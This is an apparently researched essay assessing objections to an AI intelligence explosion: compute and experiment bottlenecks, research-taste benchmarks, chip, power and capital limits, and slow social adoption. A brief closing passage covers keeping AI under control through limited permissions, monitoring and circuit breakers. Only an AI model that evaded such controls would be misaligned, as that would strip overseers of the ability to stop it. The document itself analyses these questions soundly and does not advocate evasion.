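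The reproduction number can also fall back below 1. Burtsev assumes that any one approach to AI has a limit, and that difficulty rises without bound as researchers get close to it. In his main example, difficulty rises twice as fast halfway to the limit as at the start, and five times as fast 80% of the way there. So a distant limit has little effect at first, as noted in the reply to Benthall, but it starts to matter well before anyone reaches it. A major discovery could move the limit further away.

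Some parts of AI training have known limits. For example, Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half the chip's capacity, no AI can make it more than twice as efficient. Other parts of training have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again. In another model, which compares research to picking apples, Cunningham expects AI to find the easy gains first. If it does, progress could be rapid for a while and then slow down, even though many harder gains remain.

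Burtsev's model also gives a reason not to judge the loop by one company. Laboratories hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and use some of the same tools. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own improvements. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but if improvements at each also add 0.5 at the other, the number for the pair is 1.1, which is enough to sustain one. An estimate based on a single company's engineers, such as the 9%, leaves out any effect the company and its rivals have on each other's progress.

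## Objection: experiments and human judgment slow the loop

A laboratory that automated its research could run a million copies of its best model as researchers. Even if the copies had plenty of good ideas, they would have to share the same chips to run their experiments, and people might still have to decide which ideas to test. Chips or human judgment could then limit progress, however many copies the laboratory ran.

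### Amdahl's law

A rule from computer architecture, Amdahl's law, gives the total speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

How much AI speeds up a research project depends on what share of the work it speeds up and how many times faster that work goes. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 spent on writing code and analysing results and 20 on waiting for experiments to finish. AI that does the coding and analysis 10 times as fast cuts the 80 days to 8. The project then takes 28 days, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would leave the 20 days of waiting, so the project could never go more than five times as fast.

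Making the AI 100 times as fast instead of 10 times raises the total speed-up only from 3.6 times to 4.8 times. This is one reason engineers can report huge gains from AI while their laboratory's progress speeds up much less.

The law treats the 20 days as fixed. But a researcher with unlimited time to think might find a shorter experiment that answers the same question, so the true ceiling depends on how far thinking can replace experiments.

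### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other, as gas can for electricity in heating a house. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, like taxis and taxi drivers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If research labour and experimental compute have equal weight, a standard formula for research output is

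output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of compute times labour, a form known as Cobb-Douglas. When σ is 0, the inputs are perfect complements, and output depends only on whichever is scarcer. If both inputs start at 1 and compute stays there, adding labour has these effects:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
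|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | None |

The row for 0.5 matches Amdahl's law for a job in which AI speeds up exactly half the work. Any σ below 1 limits output, but the limit can be very high. At 0.9, a laboratory could in theory get up to 512 times as much research from the same chips, but approaching that limit would take an enormous number of automated researchers.

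### Four laboratories and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their theory, if σ is above 1, software alone could drive an explosion, provided that research effort grows faster than ideas become harder to find. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires each improvement to make the next one easier to find. If that were the case, a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

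Their method relies on prices. If a company can use chips in place of researchers, it will buy many more chips when compute becomes cheap relative to salaries. Compute did become much cheaper over those years, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, so compute and labour look like good substitutes.

The second model counts experiments instead of raw compute, assuming that researchers need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the company's largest. These experiments became more expensive even as compute became cheaper. If the price of compute halves while the largest training run grows tenfold, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. The companies kept paying for such experiments instead of switching to more staff, and the estimate for σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable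 from zero, and a σ of zero would make experiments and labour perfect complements.

The data can't settle which model is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the staff counts don't separate researchers from everyone else. The estimates of research compute are the weakest part. Whitfill and Wu took OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research to training compute, one to three, from a single press report and applied it to every company and year. In the second model, this amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed.

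The first model's estimate of 2.58 is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. It fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu used a different method. They describe their results as qualitatively similar across such checks, but 2.58 and 0.89 are on opposite sides of the threshold that matters most in their theory.

Both later joined Cunningham and colleagues in writing a paper that calls the findings inconclusive. It proposes that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare the results, perhaps using AI labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

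### Gains that appear only at large scale

The second model would be more convincing if small experiments missed important discoveries, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that they do. An earlier study estimated that training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace that gain to particular inventions by removing improvements from a small modern model and measuring how much more compute it then needed.

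Most of the tested changes made less than a twofold difference. All of them together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, made the small model only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

But the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about eightfold at a weak level of performance to 29-fold at a stronger one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives an advantage of about 352-fold. After 2022, developers also adopted a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from, which gave another 3.7-fold gain. These two changes account for 88% of the doublings in the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

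Some of what looks like steady invention may therefore be old ideas growing more valuable, a gain that Davidson expects to disappear once compute stops growing. Laboratories short of compute would also find it harder to make the next discovery of this kind, because an idea that helps greatly at full scale may look mediocre or even harmful in a small test.

The large figures are extrapolations, since the biggest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data, which Patel and Han found to matter more than model design. Gains from better data might depend less on scale, in which case a shortage of compute would slow progress less.

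### Lossy self-improvement

Factors other than compute could also slow an automated laboratory. In his March 2026 Interconnects essay on lossy self-improvement, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects three kinds of friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

One objection is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on test text, but building a leading model means improving many things at once without damaging any of them. Lambert says that over 90% of the challenge in the later training stages is getting the last 1% to 3% of performance. He saw similar excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, about AutoML, software that automatically searches for better model designs, but it never changed his job.

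Each additional agent also helps less than the one before. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects a model assigning the tasks to run into the same difficulty, partly because similar models tend to come up with similar solutions.

The third friction is company politics. Compute is so expensive that leaders will always argue over which projects get it, and they are unlikely to leave billions of dollars' worth to AI without supervision. Lambert considers this friction minor but thinks better models won't remove it.

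These frictions are plausible, but they show only that some of the gain is lost. Progress would stay roughly linear only if the losses grew about as fast as the models' contribution, and Lambert doesn't measure either. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is some evidence against his prediction. It doesn't refute the prediction, because he also expected a huge step in 2026 as engineering became automated, and a single increase in speed is different from continuing acceleration.

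### From automatic tuning to replacing a whole field

If a company announced that its AI had built its own successor, that could mean several very different things. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and co-author of the 2025 essay on AI as a normal technology, described the possibilities in a keynote in Seoul, published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026).

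At the low end of AI self-improvement, a model suggests many small changes to its design or data, and a computer tests them and keeps those that work. Narayanan calls this "glorified hyperparameter search". Hyperparameters are the settings that researchers choose before training. Replacing one researcher would be a much greater achievement, and replacing a company's entire research staff would be greater still. At the high end, AI would replace the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas go into improving AI. Narayanan regards humanlike general intelligence and superintelligence as separate achievements that would not automatically follow even from successful self-improvement.

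He thinks self-improvement could soon make models much faster and more efficient, since a computer can measure speed and efficiency. He is more doubtful that it could make them more creative, because nobody knows how to test for creativity.

The range is a good reason not to read too much into an announcement, but it is a weaker argument that an explosion can't happen. A company wouldn't need to reproduce all the field's work, because much of it never ends up in a leading model, and the company's automated researchers could read whatever outsiders published.

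### More knowledge from the same chips

People who expect an explosion accept that experiments need compute, but think that better researchers would learn more from the same amount, perhaps by running smaller experiments. If a laboratory can predict the result of a full-size run from one a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size run.

Whitfill and Wu include this in their second model and find that a fixed advantage of this kind does not affect whether an explosion happens. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large runs from small ones. Work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that this is possible, because they detected the transformer's growing advantage by comparing tiny models of several sizes. But they already knew which design had won, and a laboratory sorting through thousands of untested ideas would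 not have that knowledge.

Greater efficiency is a weaker answer to this objection than it seems. A method that halves the compute needed for training also halves the compute needed for an experiment on last year's model. But the laboratory will use the same method to train a better model this year, and testing ideas on a model that good will take as much compute as before. Better engineering can also keep the chips busier, but only until they are never idle.

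When choosing experiments, a researcher who can predict which ideas will fail doesn't need to use compute to test them. AI has recently become much better at making these predictions.

### TasteVal

Researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to choose good problems, design informative experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the part of this ability that comes into play after a problem has been chosen. Its eight open-ended tasks covered areas such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test could only propose experiments and draw conclusions from them. The same separate AI agent wrote the code and reported the results in every run, so a model couldn't score well merely by being a good programmer.

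Each attempt could use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours of computing. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and their best attempt at each task became the standard for comparison. A model that needs 10 hours of computing to match what the expert achieved in 20 has a compute multiplier of 2.

Of the 20 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4 had scored 0.03. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it doubled every 14 months.

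This is the best evidence so far that AI can ease a shortage of experimental compute, because doubling the multiplier has the same effect as getting the results in half the time on the same chip. But although the models in the study are reaching good answers much sooner, their best answers are not improving any faster. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled about every 15 months throughout.

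Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component new to the research literature. Most of the better submissions combined known methods. The human experts invented nothing either, so the result doesn't show that AI is worse than people at invention, and 40 hours on one chip may be too little for it.

The tasks were also easier to judge than most research, because each had a quick and reliable score that the model could check as it worked. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. Models were also worse than experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The experts who made the strongest attempts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored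 any gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

In a version that made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, the model got about 1.4 times as much from the same amount of computing but cost 53% more, and the margin of error includes no gain. Before running an experiment, it often wrote down its predictions and decided when it would abandon the experiment if it was failing.

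### What better experiments would do to the loop

Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the model of Cunningham and colleagues, which requires research effort to rise by about 15% for each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index. The original calculation counted only the extra work that better AI researchers do. Better taste adds a second benefit, because it makes each experiment more useful, by about 15% per point if the trend in TasteVal holds at the leading laboratories:

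gain in research effort per point = 0.15 × share of spending on experiments + value of a point × share of spending on AI researchers

Suppose the value of a point is 0.3, the highest existing estimate. A fully automated laboratory that spent half its budget on experiments and half on AI researchers would gain about 23% per point, well above the threshold. A laboratory that spent a third on people, half on experiments and a sixth on AI would gain less than 13% per point, so its progress wouldn't accelerate by itself.

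The second laboratory is probably closer to today's. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate from 2024 that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models, and another that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments rather than final training runs. The second estimate is very different from the ratio that Whitfill and Wu used, which shows how little outsiders know. Better taste therefore makes a self-sustaining loop much more likely once people are out of it, but does less to start one while people are still involved.

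In the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model by Kokotajlo, Lifland and two colleagues, the same trend raises from 51% to 88% the probability that improving taste alone would make progress accelerate. It also moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The results depend on the assumption, among others, that AI is getting better at choosing problems as fast as it is getting better at choosing experiments.

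### Judging which research is worth doing

That assumption has little support. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, in 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Another human researcher would agree with them an estimated 77% of the time. Most models scored close to chance, including some that lead on other tests.

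The human standard is itself questionable. An AI system wrote the proposals and nobody carried them out, so the "right" answer is the one researchers preferred, whether or not it would have led to better research. Researchers also agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. Baig and colleagues raised agreement to 77% by letting researchers talk in pairs and revise their scores, then keeping only confident judgments and pairs of proposals whose scores clearly differed.

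One reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that the models had no such chance to discuss and revise. The objection is fair, and more thinking helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting. With 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points either way. The test is reasonable evidence that models don't yet share experts' judgment about research directions, but much weaker evidence about whose judgment is better.

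Models do better at choosing the next step in a project already under way. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. People may therefore keep choosing the problems for some time after they have handed over almost everything else.

How much human judgment would slow the loop depends on the share of research time it takes. If that share is 5% and everything else becomes almost instantaneous, Amdahl's law implies that research could go at most 20 times as fast, which would still fit two decades of research at the earlier pace into a year.

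## Objection: chips, power, money and physical law set limits

Even a laboratory with excellent research judgment would need chips, electricity and money. Critics who say that AI must soon hit physical limits may mean the laws of physics, the engineering of today's computers, or a shortage of factories, power and money. Some of these limits are much nearer than others. The laws of physics would probably allow computers at least 100,000 times as efficient as today's, but a shortage of memory chips is already holding AI companies back.

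### How far away the laws of physics are

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing one bit of information always releases a minimum amount of heat:

minimum energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts. A recent one can perform roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second, so each operation uses about 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules. At Landauer's minimum, that would be enough energy to erase about 170 million bits. Even if an operation had to erase 1,000 bits, chips could become about 170,000 times as efficient before they reached the limit. Their efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years, and at that pace they would reach it in about 47 years. The limit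 applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erased almost nothing could in theory use even less energy.

The speed of light also limits the size of a single, very fast processor. Light travels about 15 centimetres during one clock cycle of a typical AI chip, so a machine the size of a building can't act as one. But a signal in a glass fibre covers 1,000 kilometres in about five milliseconds, so data centres in different cities can work on the same problem as long as they don't have to wait for each other's results too often.

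### Limits inside the data centre

Chips have improved mainly because manufacturers fit more transistors into the same area, and this is getting harder as the features approach the size of atoms. Designers have also made chips faster by using less precise numbers. Halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, so going from 32 bits to 4 makes it about eight times as fast. Precision can't go much below 4 bits, so this source of speed is nearly exhausted. Even so, Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, and the latest chips still follow this trend. A new design takes a few years to develop, and a new manufacturing process often takes longer.

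Memory is a worse problem. A processor has to fetch a model's parameters from memory before it can calculate with them, and it often spends more time waiting than calculating. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that the speed of 16-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's chips has doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and speed of their memory have doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Over a decade, those rates would make arithmetic about 127 times as fast and memory only about eight times as fast. To avoid waiting on memory, a chip would then have to do about 16 times as much arithmetic with each number it fetched. Engineers can achieve some of this by processing many users' requests together, so that one fetch serves them all.

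Communication delays also limit large training runs. Each chip works on part of the data, and then all the chips have to combine their results before the next step can start. If a step takes a second, a nine-month run can fit about 24 million steps. A laboratory can add chips and process more text in each step, but beyond a certain point the extra text barely improves the step. Each generation of hardware brings faster networks, but nobody knows how to avoid running the steps in sequence.

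Training for longer offers only limited help. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are uneconomic, since a run that started later, with better chips and methods, would overtake them. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% range from 2025 to 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so companies will have to replace that third with more chips or accept slower growth.

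Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. This limits how tightly engineers can pack chips together and makes cooling part of every data center project. But cooling takes a fairly small share of the power. Epoch AI assumes that a site run by one of the largest operators needs about 1.2 times as much power at peak as its computers alone. Even cooling that used no electricity would leave only about 20% more power for the computers.

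### Factories, power and money

An AI chip combines a processor, high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins them, and a shortage of any one delays the finished chip. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was scarce in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, expanded its capacity. Memory then ran short, and Epoch AI expects it to stay short through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix.

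Processors may be the next shortage. The four leading American chip designers used only about 11% of the world's most advanced processor capacity in 2024 and 2025, so they could get more by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. Outbidding them will become harder as AI takes a larger share of that capacity. Each shortage seems to last between one and three years, and relieving it exposes the next.

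The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has still doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. That is slower than in 2023, when it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Leading laboratories can grow faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. This can continue only until the laboratories are using most of the chips there are.

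The chips also need a lot of electricity. In November 2026 the largest AI data centre by power was Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 was second with 946 megawatts, though the estimates aren't precise enough to be sure of the order. The largest site now planned, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

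A utility may need years to build the power lines and substations for a site like that. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that the developers of the largest proposed campuses plan to generate their own electricity off the grid. Construction itself can be quick. Colossus 2 had no computing capacity in February 2025, and by April 2026 it had the equivalent of 560,000 H100s, a 2022 Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of computing capacity.

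The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but Epoch AI's projections fall below that trend. Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. If the trend continued from there, the record would be about 6.5 million by January 2028, but the largest site in the projections reaches only 3.7 million. The gap may shrink because the projections leave out sites where work hasn't begun. Colossus 2 shows that a builder could start a site now and have a large part of it running by January 2028.

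Money could run short before electricity does. Combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow has grown only 23%. Epoch AI calculated that spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. All five are still profitable, but FactSet (2026) reports that they are turning to debt, share sales and leasing to pay for the expansion. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow fell to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, from about $26 billion a year earlier.

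Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* projects that these companies' spending will reach $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stay roughly level until 2030. If performance per dollar kept doubling every 2.5 years, level spending would buy about 32% more computing power each year than the year before. Over three years, annual purchases would grow 2.3-fold, compared with almost 16-fold at the recent pace. However, forecasters have a poor record of predicting this spending. Between January and July 2026, Wall Street's consensus for that year rose from about $485 billion to $730 billion.

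Capital is also the only one of these limits that AI companies can relieve within weeks, or that can tighten just as fast if investors lose confidence. Cunningham and colleagues include a feedback loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips. Anthropic, for example, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, wouldn't count this as recursive self-improvement, because a system that buys more memory hasn't become better at improving itself. The loop could still speed AI up considerably, but only as fast as factories can fill the chip orders.

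### What a slowdown in compute would do

People have predicted the end of this growth before. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) warned that the computing power used in training could not keep growing at its recent rate for long. They noted that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much as a famous model from 2012, or about 5.3-fold growth a year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, though the estimate is less certain for recent years because companies have stopped publishing the figures.

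*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models how slower growth in compute would affect AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete. In the model, the time horizon depends on training compute and on algorithms, which improve only as fast as the compute for experiments allows. If compute's growth rate halves, the time horizon's growth rate halves too. A horizon that doubled every seven months, as METR found for 2019 to 2025, would then double every 14. Over three years it would grow about sixfold instead of 35-fold.

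*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a useful estimate of what happens if AI progress depends on chips, but it doesn't establish whether progress does depend on them. The paper acknowledges that its model's assumptions rule out an explosion driven by software alone. More recent data fit the model less well. Time horizons have been growing faster since 2025, although growth in sales of computing power has not sped up. The leading laboratories may have increased their own compute faster than the industry did, which could explain some of the difference.

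### Dettmers's case against superintelligence

*Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a December 2025 essay by the computer scientist Tim Dettmers, is the fullest engineering case against an intelligence explosion. Dettmers developed widely used methods for running models with low-precision numbers. He takes current AI seriously and thinks that agents should write more than 90% of code and text.

Dettmers argues that smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient but do much less for memory, because data still has to travel. He believes that chips reached their best performance for their cost around 2018, and that manufacturers have since relied on one-off improvements, such as faster memory and lower precision, which have now run out. Steady progress in AI takes exponentially more resources. Better chips used to provide the increase, but companies now have to pay for it, so Dettmers gave scaling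 one or two more years before it became physically infeasible. He argues that a superintelligence would face the same limits, so it could fill gaps in what AI can do but couldn't improve itself without bound.

Dettmers was wrong that chips had stopped improving, since performance per dollar is still on its long-term trend. He has a better case that some of the improvement came from lower precision. That eightfold gain won't happen again, so staying on the trend will require gains from another source.

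Dettmers's point about memory is also sound, and Nvidia's record supports it. But engineers have found ways around the problem faster than he expected. Epoch AI's index of the capacity to run AI agents, which includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If moving data had become a hard limit, the index should have grown more slowly than raw computing power. Epoch AI does expect the pace to slow, and Dettmers expected improvements at the level of whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027, so the limit he predicted may still come, only later than he thought.

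Scaling has not become physically infeasible either, and sites due in 2028 are already under construction. But Dettmers is right that it depends on investors' money. Training compute has grown fivefold a year and training costs 3.5-fold, so cheaper computing accounts for only about 1.4-fold a year, and higher spending for the rest. Investors could therefore stop funding this growth long before it reaches physical limits.

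His claim about exponential resources depends on the scale used. Each doubling of a model's training compute adds about the same number of points to Epoch AI's capability index, which looks like slow, linear progress. But five points on that index have corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon, so the same progress looks exponential when measured by task length.

Dettmers also compares computers to the human brain, which he thinks can't grow any larger because a pregnant woman couldn't get enough energy from food to support both her own brain and a baby's larger one. That limit would come from pregnancy, so it wouldn't apply to intelligence in general. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and the computers at New Carlisle can draw as much power as 50 million brains.

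He is more convincing when he says that a superintelligence couldn't do much to speed up the production of memory chips. It might design a better chip in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to build the factory, install the machines and test the product. He extends this argument to software, but it is much weaker there. He considers the transformer close to physically optimal, but a laboratory can keep the transformer and still improve the data and the training method. He also says that small companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai have reached frontier performance with few resources, which, if true, means that software can make up for a lot of missing hardware.

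### Whether software can do without new chips

The main reply to every limit on hardware is that better software can take the place of new chips. Cunningham and colleagues credit better algorithms with a 700-fold fall since 2019 in the training needed to match GPT-2. Chip performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, so the same gain, about nine and a half doublings, would have taken almost 24 years from better chips alone. The training methods of 2019 therefore wasted nearly all the computing power they used, and today's methods may be wasteful too.

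At about 4.5 points per doubling on Epoch AI's capability index, a 700-fold gain at the frontier would add roughly 43 points, compared with the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

There are reasons to doubt that frontier models would gain as much. GPT-2 is small by current standards, so researchers can afford to train it repeatedly until they find the cheapest recipe. They also know the target is reachable. A laboratory training its largest model yet has neither advantage. The figure also covers only text prediction, not useful work.

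Gundlach and colleagues estimate pretraining gains of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, which would compound over seven years to 17-fold and about 600-fold. GPT-2 is a small model, but its gain is close to the higher figure, so the result seems to depend heavily on what researchers measure and how.

The most serious doubt is that researchers had more chips for experiments every year between 2019 and 2026, and some of the 700-fold gain is probably due to those extra chips. Nobody has tested how far a leading laboratory would get in seven years by improving only its software, with a fixed stock of chips.

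Companies with fewer chips come closest to such a test. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model (one anyone can download) was six to seven months behind the closed models in cyber capabilities. It came from Z.ai, one of the small companies Dettmers mentions. So a company with much less hardware can stay fairly close to the leaders in at least one field. But followers have an easier task, since they can read the leaders' papers and train on their models' output.

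Existing chips could already run very many automated researchers. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the world's AI chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion words or word fragments a second with a model similar to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. If each agent needs 50 a second, that is enough for 10 million to 400 million agents at once. Laboratories have only part of the world's chips and use many of them for customers and experiments, but even 5% of the low estimate would be half a million agents. By Narayanan's count, hundreds of thousands of people contribute to AI research today.

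### Which limits would prevent an explosion

The effect of most of these limits depends on whether improvements in software can sustain an acceleration without additional chips.

| Limit | If software can sustain the loop alone | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | Cap the explosion, at a very high level | Make little difference, because progress slows down much earlier |
| Memory, communication and heat | Cap what existing chips can do, and lengthen each round of improvement | Slow progress down |
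| Chip factories, power and capital | Delay the start, and limit how many copies of the AI can run | Prevent an explosion, unless supply itself starts to accelerate |

Of these limits, only the laws of physics would prevent an intelligence explosion in every case, and only if "explosion" means that capabilities grow to infinity. Those laws leave plenty of room for a rapid rise to superintelligence.

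The effect of a chip shortage depends on whether software improvements alone can sustain the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. If they can, a memory shortage that lasts through 2027 might delay an intelligence explosion by a year or two, and the laboratories would then have more chips when it began. If they can't, AI progress can accelerate only when the supply of chips does, and factories and power stations take years to build. The best estimates for 2025 and early 2026 put the loop below the strength needed to sustain itself, though it was getting stronger.

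AI could eventually also speed up the supply of chips, by earning the money for new factories or by helping to design and run them. Cunningham and colleagues expect these economic feedback loops to be slower than the one in software. An explosion that depended on them would probably take years, and outsiders could see it coming, because a company can't hide a two-gigawatt data centre the way it can hide a better algorithm.

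The engineering limits are the hardest to judge, because nobody knows how much more performance better software could get from existing chips. A limit of another 700-fold would be too high to offer much reassurance, whereas a limit of threefold would end an explosion on today's hardware almost immediately.

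## Objection: society adopts new technology slowly

Even a laboratory with unlimited chips could change only its own models. Hospitals, employers and governments would still have to put those models to use, and they have usually taken decades to absorb a powerful technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they expect the effects on society to come gradually. Their case has four premises:

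1. An advance in AI has to pass through several stages before it changes the economy, and each stage has its own speed.
2. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and for good reason.
3. Capability is not the same as power.
4. People can keep control of AI without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs.

### From a new model to a changed workplace

In slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process into four stages:

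| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Trials of how much the product helps professionals | Models can do a task, but not reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | People have to learn to use the product safely |
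| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

A benchmark record is therefore evidence only about methods. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions.

Products also need real-world experience. As Cotra explained in a debate with Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, systems such as self-driving cars have to encounter real failures to learn from them. That takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects. The program AlphaZero taught itself to play superhuman chess in a few hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades.

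Adoption is slower where errors can ruin lives. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A more complex tool from the health-records company Epic predicted sepsis accurately in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help to decide whether a patient needs them. Such failures give hospitals good reason to wait for outside tests before adopting a tool like this.

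### Power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much more power than their distant ancestors, though their brains are nearly the same, because they have better tools and knowledge. An AI system could likewise be very capable but have little power if the people running it limit what it can access. Narayanan and Kapoor would do this with ordinary engineering, such as giving a system only the permissions its task requires, monitoring it, and installing circuit breakers that stop it automatically. They also see no useful sense in which AI will be more intelligent than people who use AI.

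*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, objects that this last claim is true by definition, since every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the person using it. In chess, Garry Kasparov maintained until at least 2017 that a human and a computer together could beat the best computer, although the human had stopped contributing anything by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as an exception because it depends on calculation speed. But speed wasn't the obstacle in predicting the shapes of proteins, where people were stuck at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

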